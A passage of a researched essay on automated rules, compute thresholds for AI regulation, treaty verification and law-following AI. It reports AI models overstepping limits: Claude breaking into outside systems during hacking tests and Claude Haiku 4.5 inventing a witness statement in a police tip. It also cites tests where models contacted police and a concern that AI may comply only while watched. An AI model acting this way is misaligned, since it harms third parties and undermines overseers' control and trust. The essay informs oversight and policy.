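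New and revised rules did have an effect. For 160 of them, the researchers checked whether the project's files obeyed the rule in the five commits before the change and in those after it. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. It peaked at 76% in the commit that changed the rule and fell to about 65% four or five commits later. The researchers think stale rules and ever longer prompts may explain the decline. The initial rise is partly due to developers often fixing the relevant files in the same commit in which they write a rule.

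These projects were small, and about half had a single contributor. The rules were instructions for an agent, and no one punished a breach. Still, a company that writes instructions for a model judge has the same reasons to add rules and the same reluctance to delete them. Every complaint about a missed violation suggests a new prohibition, so the number of forbidden acts could grow for years without anyone deciding to make the policy stricter.

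### Searching 481 million transcripts

In 2026, Anthropic used its Claude model to judge millions of transcripts. Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests of its hacking ability, after a configuration error connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for further cases. An early scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

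No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so the practical alternative to using a model judge was to search far fewer. False alarms are a serious problem at this scale, since wrongly flagging 0.1% of transcripts would have produced about 9,200. Missed cases are harder to estimate. The judge found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a judge that misses half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time.

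The result also depends on where Anthropic set the threshold. "Similar or worse severity" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and a model could do many things on the internet that its maker would regret without coming close to that severity. Anthropic published a list of such actions a month later.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company considers much less severe than the break-ins. One is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In the best-known case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

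Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a model whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Nobody had asked the model to report a crime, but it wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, which contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form on the night of 18 July.

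The instructions told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. A false lead in a murder case is arguably destructive, so a careful reader might have concluded that the instructions already banned submitting one, but whoever wrote "destructive" was probably thinking of deleted data. Adding a rule against submitting forms, the obvious fix and the one the developers in the coding study would have chosen, would block too much because many search boxes are also forms.

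According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures. It also says people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it relies on training and on separate classifiers to flag bad behaviour as well. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such actions.

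The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to them. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

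Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The company has an interest in that reading, but the facts fit it. The tip named no suspect, and the model had nothing to gain. This case differs from the behaviour described in O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models*, in which Claude models in research tests tried to contact the police when someone asked them to do something that might be illegal. Those models had treated someone's conduct as wrongdoing and acted on it. Haiku had no conduct to assess. It filled in a form the way such forms are usually filled in, and in doing so invented a witness statement.

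The case is therefore poor evidence of how well an AI system would judge violations if that were its job, and a single incident can't establish how often models make false reports. It does show that a model can make an accusation without first judging that anyone did anything. Tests like AIReg-Bench would not detect this, because they score a model's verdicts on cases people chose for it. A company that connects a model to a reporting channel would also need to test how the model behaves when there is nothing to report.

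The recipient's rules about who may report a violation also matter. Governments have argued for years about who may send the letter that restores sanctions on Iran, but anyone can send the Philadelphia police an anonymous tip. The police could require proof of identity, which would stop most automated tips but also some from frightened witnesses.

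## Triggers in agreements that limit AI

Governments that regulate powerful AI models need a trigger that works before anyone knows what a model can do. Most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) poses "systemic risk". California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers may exceed these thresholds, but they then take on duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Some researchers propose treaties that would ban training above thresholds like these.

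### Why regulators count operations

Regulators want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Compute is only an indirect proxy for this, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) acknowledges while recommending it. But it is practical, because leading models need a great deal of compute and developers can estimate the amount before training starts. Tests of a model's abilities can't be run until the model exists, and they can't cover every risk. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a large training run is a fairly visible industrial event, because it needs chips, power and coordination. California's legislature had earlier passed a bill with a cost threshold of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

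There are two common ways to estimate the total. A rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training compute can also be estimated by counting chips. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and average 40% of that speed, perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act include a separate annex on training compute. A developer and a regulator with the same records should get similar answers, because these conversion rules, unlike the formula for Soviet nuclear tests, don't depend on rock that nobody can inspect.

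In EU law, training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it poses systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest this by showing that the model's abilities pose no such risk. The Commission can also designate other models itself. The guidelines contain a lower cut-off for what counts as a "general-purpose" model. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission raised it from 10²² to 10²³ between the draft and the final version. A model trained with 5 × 10²² operations met the draft cut-off but not the final one, although the Act had not changed.

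### How a fixed number drifts

Better training methods and data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the amount falls threefold a year, a system that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A company could then train an equally capable model far below California's threshold, and about a month later it could train one below the European threshold too.

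The real rate may be much higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, puts it at around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho calls this a best guess that might change from day to day. The table applies his range to a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
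|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (the example above) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

Other estimates vary almost as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.2-fold, based on the falling price of running openly available models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates sixfold, but its range runs from no gain to fiftyfold, largely because three families of models yielded different estimates of how much extra compute helps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, gets its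 high figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by looking at the cheapest model to reach each level of ability.

These studies work backwards from models that companies happened to release, often without knowing how much compute went into them. Ho reports a criticism that one of his earlier estimates could be up to nine times too fast because it assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods. The direction of the trend is hardly in doubt, but a legislator can't tell from these figures whether a threshold will last seven months or three years.

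The largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a developer goes from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations in about 17 months. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the institute's draft treaty. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, much as the $10,000 reporting rule covered more and more bank customers, while the models that can be built below it become more capable.

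Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise about fivefold a year, whereas one meant to identify models with a particular dangerous ability should fall, perhaps tenfold a year. If both started at 10²⁶ operations, they would differ by a factor of 2,500 after two years. SB 53 takes the first approach. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition to keep it matched to frontier models. In the same statute, the legislature acknowledged that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks, but left them to later laws.

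### Compute that the thresholds leave out

A developer might try to stay below a threshold by training in stages. SB 53 prevents this by adding the operations used in the original run to those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further training to adapt a model. An original run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations followed by 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning would exceed the threshold of 10²⁶.

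Training that several companies share is harder to deal with. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This threshold is only indicative under the guidelines. Three companies that each added 30% would nearly double the total compute without any of them crossing it. Most companies would stay far below it, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

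A small model can also learn from a large model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the small model kept 97% of the large one's abilities and used 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a developer could distil a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 3 × 10²⁴. The AI Act's preamble counts compute spent on generating artificial training data, which may cover some distillation. SB 53 does not mention distillation.

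Companies also spend compute after training, on inference, which means running the finished model. A model that reasons for longer, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer, can do more than its training compute would suggest. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that none attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests measuring both:

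score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

If training and inference are weighted equally, ten times as much inference would make up for doing only a tenth as much training. The paper calls this measure imperfect. It would also be awkward as a legal trigger, because customers often decide, after a model's release, how long it runs.

Ranking models by training compute has already failed in at least one prominent case. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored higher, 2.65 to 2.09, on a scale of ability that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks.

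### Chips that report or refuse large runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI treaties or for ways to verify them. Only four specify thresholds, and their bans on training start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The lowest of these limits is in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. The treaty would also require monitoring of any training run above 10²² operations. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

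Several proposals would build enforcement into the chips. In one design, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, which an authority renews if the owner has complied. Other chips would record their work, limit how fast they exchange data, or shut down on command. Chips that report or block an undeclared run are tripwires because they impose no penalty, though a halted run could cost its owner a lot of money.

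A single chip's operation count does not show whether the chip is part of a banned run. If 20,000 chips share a run of 10²⁶ operations, each performs 5 × 10²¹, which takes nearly five months at the speed assumed earlier. A chip that answers customers' questions for five months performs just as many. Somebody therefore has to add up the records of many chips, or the chip has to test a further proxy, such as how fast it exchanges data with its neighbours. Large training runs usually need thousands of chips in constant contact. Training methods that tolerate slow connections would defeat that test, which is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research on them.

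Chips like these would make it hard to hide a large run inside a registered facility. This approach would miss older chips that lack the mechanism, and perhaps consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave to later research. New chips are fairly easy to track because a handful of companies make the essential parts and machines. Of the 20.2 million existing AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

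MIRI's draft treaty would give a government five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. An Executive Council could then arbitrate, but it would start with only two members, the United States and China, and decide by unanimous consent. Either could block a finding against itself, so the council could deadlock in the most important disputes, as the Security Council did over who may declare a breach by Iran.

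### Inspections without an accuser

Chips outside the system must be found another way. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of what a facility looks like with the time it would need, again at 40% of full speed.

| H100-equivalent chips | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size | 3 days | 29 days |
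| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 290 days | 8 years |

Satellites can usually find a 10,000-chip facility but not smaller ones. A 1,000-chip facility could therefore break the draft treaty's limit in a month without being conspicuous. If compute needs fall tenfold a year, a developer could also use a tenth as many chips each year and still get the same ability in the same time. The 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single analysis of public images, which found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that tried to hide its chips might conceal even a larger site.

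Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose that compute anomalies automatically trigger an inspection. A monitoring network would combine data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use. A building that drew a steady 10 megawatts but contained no declared data centre might trigger one. This is meant to avoid relying on governments to make accusations, which they are reluctant to do against a country with a powerful ally. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand short-notice inspections since 1997, but none had done so by 2025.

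The network would catch large undeclared sites, but it could mistake smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines for data centres because they also use power steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If the network wrongly flagged 1% of these data centres, inspectors would make at most 13 needless visits at the higher cut-off but up to 300 at the lower one. The network would also miss a banned run in a declared data centre if the owner passed it off as work for customers.

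*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, lists automatic triggers among six measures of how strong a treaty's verification is. An automatic trigger is harder to block but not necessarily more accurate. In the network that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, whoever set the anomaly threshold would largely decide whom to inspect. They leave the threshold's calibration to later work and would give the inspections to a new international organisation. Past practice offers some support for that choice, since *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that institutions carried out 9 of 13 challenge verifications in older treaties. But if a government said that the network had mistaken a smelter for a data centre, the inspectors could settle the matter only if the government let them in.

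Better monitoring may make agreement harder. Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare their large training runs to each other. Data that confirm the size of a run can also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. A government that fears this will share less, and its rival will then demand more. Governments would also have to agree on how to calculate the size of a run spread over several sites and on when better methods had made the threshold obsolete. Daley regards these as partly political questions, because opponents of a treaty can present any conceivable way to cheat as proof that the treaty cannot be verified.

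### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described enforcement without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise it as preventive sabotage by rivals in response to any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data centre.

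Critics answered that nobody can say what counts as such a bid. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that MAIM lacks the clear red lines of nuclear deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold added in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would have to judge a rival's progress by proxies such as chips and data centres, so they might miss a breakthrough that needed little compute or attack a project that threatened no one.

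Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need an exact line, and that governments can reduce the uncertainty by telling each other what they would not tolerate. The clearest candidate is an "intelligence recursion", the strategy's term for AI systems taking over AI research and building their own successors.

The threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is vague, but a vague threat can deter, and Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons are vague too. However, a nuclear attack is a single event, whereas research becomes automated by degrees. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the spring of 2025 and about 8% a year later. It takes the rise as a sign of help from AI. A gradual rise like this has no clear point at which a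 rival should attack or the country being watched should stop. MIRI's draft treaty also allows military strikes as a last resort, but its Executive Council would review whether they had been necessary and proportionate, whereas under MAIM the attacker alone would judge that.

### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

AI companies can test their models directly instead of relying on compute. Since 2023, leading developers have published safety frameworks that describe dangerous abilities and the precautions the developers will take once a model has them. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides when to revise either. The table compares successive versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

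| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "High" biological risk | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or helps someone with basic training create a threat (2023) | Helps someone with a basic technical background create a known threat (2025) |
| OpenAI: persuasion | One of four tracked risks (2023) | No longer a tracked risk (2025) |
| Anthropic: autonomy | Low-level autonomous abilities call for stricter safeguards (2023) | Autonomy in software work calls for further assessment (2024) |
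| Anthropic: new tests | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months (2023) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of further fine-tuning (2024) |

OpenAI's 2025 revision moved help for experts up to its "Critical" level, where it counts only if the novel threat is "highly dangerous". A model that helped an expert devise a less dangerous novel threat would have met the 2023 threshold for "High" but not the 2025 one. OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

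Some of the wording limits drift. The 2025 text compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. If it used current tools as the baseline, each new model would have to improve on the last one to count as dangerous. Anthropic's "effective compute" includes gains from better methods as well as raw operations, which addresses the main weakness of a fixed number. But the company has to estimate those gains, and published estimates differ by large factors.

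Anthropic later changed the response as well. Its policy had committed the company to hold back a model whenever safeguards fell short. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic no longer made this commitment unilaterally, partly on the grounds that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace of development.

SB 53 gives these private thresholds some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it may rewrite the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold can therefore raise the threshold first.

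### Does the EU law cover tests inside a laboratory?

The AI Act's compute threshold can apply long before a model is released. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption matters because testing can do harm, as Claude's accidental break-ins did during Anthropic's hacking tests.

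Developers can argue that the exemption covers such tests, since it explicitly mentions testing and makes no exception for large models. The opposing argument is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything before release.

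Article 2's exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A laboratory exercise that reaches the internet by mistake doesn't clearly fit that definition, even if it reaches a stranger's server.

The exemption's wording covers only the time before release, so it is strongest for a model that has never left the laboratory and weakest for models already on sale. As the developers read it, a company could train a model with far more than 10²⁵ operations and test it for months before the duty to control its risks began.

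## Who should be able to change or override an automated rule

The European Union could amend the exemption in its AI Act to settle whether the Act covers laboratory tests, just as companies can rewrite their own safety thresholds. A rule that is easy to revise can keep up with new facts, but whoever controls the revisions can also change it to suit themselves. People therefore disagree about how much of an automated rule should be open to change and who should be able to change it.

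### Rules that could last for millions of years

Institutions have always struggled to keep a rule's meaning fixed, because the people who apply it die and their successors read it differently. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can, would remove this obstacle. According to the paper, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, such AI could keep the institution pursuing the same goals for at least millions of years.

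A written constitution leaves some cases in doubt, so the founders would also store minds that understand what they wanted. These could be AI systems trained on the founders' values or, if it becomes possible, detailed simulations of the founders' brains. When an unforeseen case arises, the institution would start up a copy of a stored mind, explain the case and ask how the rule applies. In Hart's example of a ban on vehicles in a park, officials could ask a stored mind whether the ban covers electric scooters, even long after the person who wrote it had died.

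A human judge would change over the course of a thousand such questions, because the judge remembers them and grows older. With an AI system, the institution can delete each copy after it answers and start the next case with a fresh one. AI systems that have to learn on the job could drift, but fresh copies of the original could check whether their goals had shifted.

Digital storage can also resist physical decay. Suppose the institution keeps nine copies of a file, and each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, software resets every bit to the value that most copies hold. A bit then goes wrong only if it flips in at least five copies in the same year. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 8 trillion.

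The argument is about what would be technically possible, and it assumes developers can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. Putting questions to a mind stored in 2040 is also difficult, because it knows nothing about the inventions of 2340. Someone has to describe them, and the description may decide the ruling. Whoever writes it has much the same power as the operator of an oracle. Several AI systems could write separate descriptions, but they would all have to learn about the world after 2040, which exposes them to the drift that the stored mind avoids.

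### For and against keeping a rule fixed

A stable rule makes promises credible. A country that destroys its weapons under a treaty has to trust that the treaty will mean the same thing afterward. Stability also means that people who do the same thing in different years get the same treatment. And it protects the rule from capture, because interest groups have a reason to seek control of any power to revise it.

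On the other hand, a permanent rule makes its drafters' mistakes permanent. If the Threshold Test Ban Treaty had permanently fixed the American seismic correction of 1977, lawful Soviet tests would have kept looking illegal no matter how much seismologists learned. Moral mistakes can be worse. The US Constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment of that clause before then. This gave the slave states the credible promise that the founders wanted to make. The promise had an end date, but the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would not need one.

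The case against drift and the case against permanence conflict less than they seem to. Most complaints about drift concern changes that nobody announced or that the wrong people made, such as a supplier's faulty upgrade. Most complaints about permanence concern the loss of open, authorised revision. A system could block the first kind of change and still allow open, authorised revision, and the machinery that preserves a rule could also preserve a procedure for amending it. But a society only amends a bad rule if it finds out that the rule is bad, and strict enforcement may make this harder to discover.

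### Should the law make crime impossible?

Legal scholars have debated this mostly in connection with machinery that exists or soon could. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) examines "impossibility structures", government mandates that prevent everyone from committing an offence, including people no court has found dangerous. Such a structure would brake a car before it ran a red light, whereas a red-light camera leads to a fine afterwards.

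Rich's main example is a sensor, partly funded by the US government, that would measure a driver's blood alcohol from their breath or skin and stop a drunk person from driving. Drunk driving killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths. In 2021 Congress told the transport regulator to require such technology in new cars, but the regulator missed its 2024 deadline.

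Such a sensor would treat all drivers alike, which is the best argument against lenient enforcement. When many people break a law, somebody chooses whom to punish, and Rich points out that race, politics or personal dislike can influence the choice. Critics of American sobriety checkpoints, for example, say that police can set them up mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Fresno punished 0.4% of its watering violations, and the written rule gave no guidance on which households to punish. Such leniency is hard to challenge because an officer who lets someone go usually leaves no record.

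Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* sets out another argument for strictness, that frustration with perfectly enforced bad laws could push politicians to improve them. Fresno offers some support, since complaints led the city to act, although it dropped the automated enforcement and kept the rule. In Australia, however, welfare recipients complained about Robodebt for years before the government stopped it. The argument seems to work best for people politicians already listen to.

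Rich worries most that bad laws would never reach a court. Mildred and Richard Loving got Virginia's ban on interracial marriage overturned by appealing their convictions for breaking it. The Supreme Court struck down Texas's bans on flag burning and gay sex after similar appeals. An impossibility structure prevents the violation, so there are no defendants or public trials, and people may not know that the government has taken an option away from them. Custers (2023) likewise argues in *The right to break the law?* that perfect enforcement by technology impedes the development of legal systems.

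Legislatures may also need some people to break a law before they change it. *The Value of Breaking the Law*, by the security expert Schneier, quotes an essay which notes that Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, although its sodomy laws had in effect made homosexuality illegal until 2001. The essay suggests that if the state had enforced those laws perfectly since the 1850s, few voters would have had the experience that led them to support same-sex marriage.

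Nobody can test this claim because no society has enforced such laws perfectly. Lawbreaking is also not the only route to reform. American courts sometimes hear a challenge from a person who has not yet broken a law but faces a credible threat of prosecution, and legislatures repeal laws after ordinary debate. The danger also varies with the law. Rich says the ban on drunk driving does not seem open to attack as fundamentally unjust, as Virginia's marriage law was, though he notes that some people call drunk driving laws unjust or bad policy. Legislators can't always tell which of their laws will later look unjust, and Virginia's legislators were confident in their marriage law.

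Errors matter even when the law is good. If 200 million cars each started 1,000 times a year and the sensor wrongly blocked one sober start in 100,000, it would strand sober drivers 2 million times a year. When a government takes away something the Constitution protects, American courts weigh the person's interest, the government's interest, the risk of error, and the value of extra safeguards. Rich thinks the sensor would have to keep records so that a wrongly blocked driver could seek a remedy, even though the same records would reveal when people drink.

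### AI that obeys the law by design

A newer proposal applies built-in compliance to AI systems themselves. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and does not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) find the case strongest for agents that work for governments. Legal immunity and pardons often protect officials from the consequences of unlawful acts, and fear of prison does not restrain a software agent.

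Supporters prefer the law to a list of moral values as a guide for AI agents, partly because legal systems have established ways to settle disputes over meaning. But an agent can't wait for a court ruling before it sends an email, so O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having it predict what a court would decide. Suppose the agent estimates a 30% chance that a court would find a planned transaction illegal. It would refuse if its cut-off were 20% but go ahead if it were 40%. No statute sets this cut-off, so whoever chooses it determines how cautiously every copy of the agent behaves. Designers also have to choose whether the agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose when the two differ.

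O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that perfect obedience is probably the wrong goal for many laws. If software monitored all compliance with the European Union's data protection rules, for example, provisions that regulators rarely enforce could take effect in ways legislators never intended.

Predicting how courts will rule works fairly well once a court has changed the law, because the agent can read the new judgment. It works less well before then, since courts usually change the law when somebody brings a case. If agents everywhere refuse to do whatever earlier courts disapproved of, fewer people will test the old rulings, and the agents will keep predicting that courts will follow them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems that never contest entrenched interpretations would create new and perhaps thornier problems.

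An agent that acted on its own reading of the law would be riskier, because millions of copies could adopt a reading that no court has accepted. As a middle course, the agent could comply but tell its user that the ruling looks wrong, so that a person can go to court. Even then, one judge's decision could change the behaviour of every agent overnight. One suggested safeguard is to send such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

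*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes restating the law in a form that AI agents can follow and that can be applied quickly and cheaply each time they act. Whoever restates it would face the same choices as the 52 programmers who coded a speed limit, with far more at stake. The paper is more persuasive about a gap in today's technical standards for agents, which can establish that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for what it did.

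Guenther argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that all such plans are circular. If people use AI both to write laws and to secure compliance, the legal regulation of AI comes to depend on AI. Some of the power to change the system must therefore lie outside it.

### Six ways to control change

Designers can combine several methods of controlling change. Each is suited to some routes of drift and nearly useless against others.

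| Design | Drift it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Changing circumstances around a fixed rule | Time spent renewing rules that work |
| Published change log | Quiet changes to thresholds, equipment or instructions | People learn how far they can go |
| Fixed test cases, rerun after every update | Changes in measurement or interpretation | Someone has to agree on the right answers |
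| Neutral body | Disputed interpretations | Slow and expensive decisions |
| Delay before irreversible action | Any route, if someone notices the error in time | A slower response to real violations |
| Human approval | Cases where the trigger no longer fits the rule's purpose | Staff |

An expiry date makes people look at a rule they would otherwise forget. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions might not have lasted fifty years if Congress had had to renew it every ten. But renewal can become a formality, and a useful rule can lapse because nobody agrees on a replacement, as New START did in February 2026. Deadlines also encourage haste. Britain, France and Germany sent their letter about Iran as their deadline approached, without completing the nuclear deal's dispute procedure.

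From a published log, a forum's members could learn that their moderator now runs on a different language model. But nobody can log a change they don't know about. The entry for England's motorway cameras in 2019 would have been "equipment upgrade", and people could have found the fault only by comparing the cameras with the roadside signs.

Rerunning a fixed set of test cases could catch such a fault if the set included cases the fault affects. If an update flips 1% of a model's verdicts, 200 randomly chosen cases have an 87% chance of including at least one flipped verdict. If it flips 0.1%, the chance falls to 18%, and the operator would need about 3,000 cases to raise it to 95%.

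O'Keefe and colleagues note that test cases can leak into a model's training data, that developers can game them, and that they may not remain valid over time. After the British court ruling of 2021 on volunteers who carry blood to hospitals, a test that still treated them as exempt from speed limits would have marked correct answers wrong. Replacing outdated cases solves this problem but makes it harder to compare this year's system with last year's. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, adds that an AI system might obey the law during testing and break it once oversight weakens.

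A neutral body can settle what a rule means if both sides accept its authority, a condition that was not met in the dispute over Iran. It also needs the power to change the automated system. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard Australian welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that Robodebt's averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal to a higher court, and it went on averaging everyone else's income. Appeals can add little burden if they are rare, as in baseball, where a team loses its right to challenge after two failed challenges.

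A delay helps only if somebody notices the problem before the delay ends. The DAO's code held withdrawn money for about four weeks, which was long enough because the theft was obvious within hours. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip that its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, so a month's delay would not have helped without better monitoring. Waiting can also do harm, because if a lending program waited a day before selling collateral, the collateral might no longer cover the loan.

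For some systems, human approval requires fewer staff than one might expect. At two minutes each, reviewing the 6 million activations of the affected motorway cameras would have taken 200,000 hours, or about 28 full-time reviewers over the four years. But a reviewer who saw only a photograph, a speed and a limit would have approved the wrongful cases too, because the limit was wrong. Reviewers need information that the machine lacked and the freedom to disagree with it. They also need a reason to keep checking carefully, because if 99% of the alarms are correct, someone who approves everything will be right 99% of the time.

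The right combination of safeguards depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the response. A wrongful fine is easy to refund, so a log, regular tests and a simple appeal process may be enough. For a missile launch, all three would come too late, so the main protections are a delay, human approval and a trigger that is very hard to meet by accident.

### Deciding when to stop the machine

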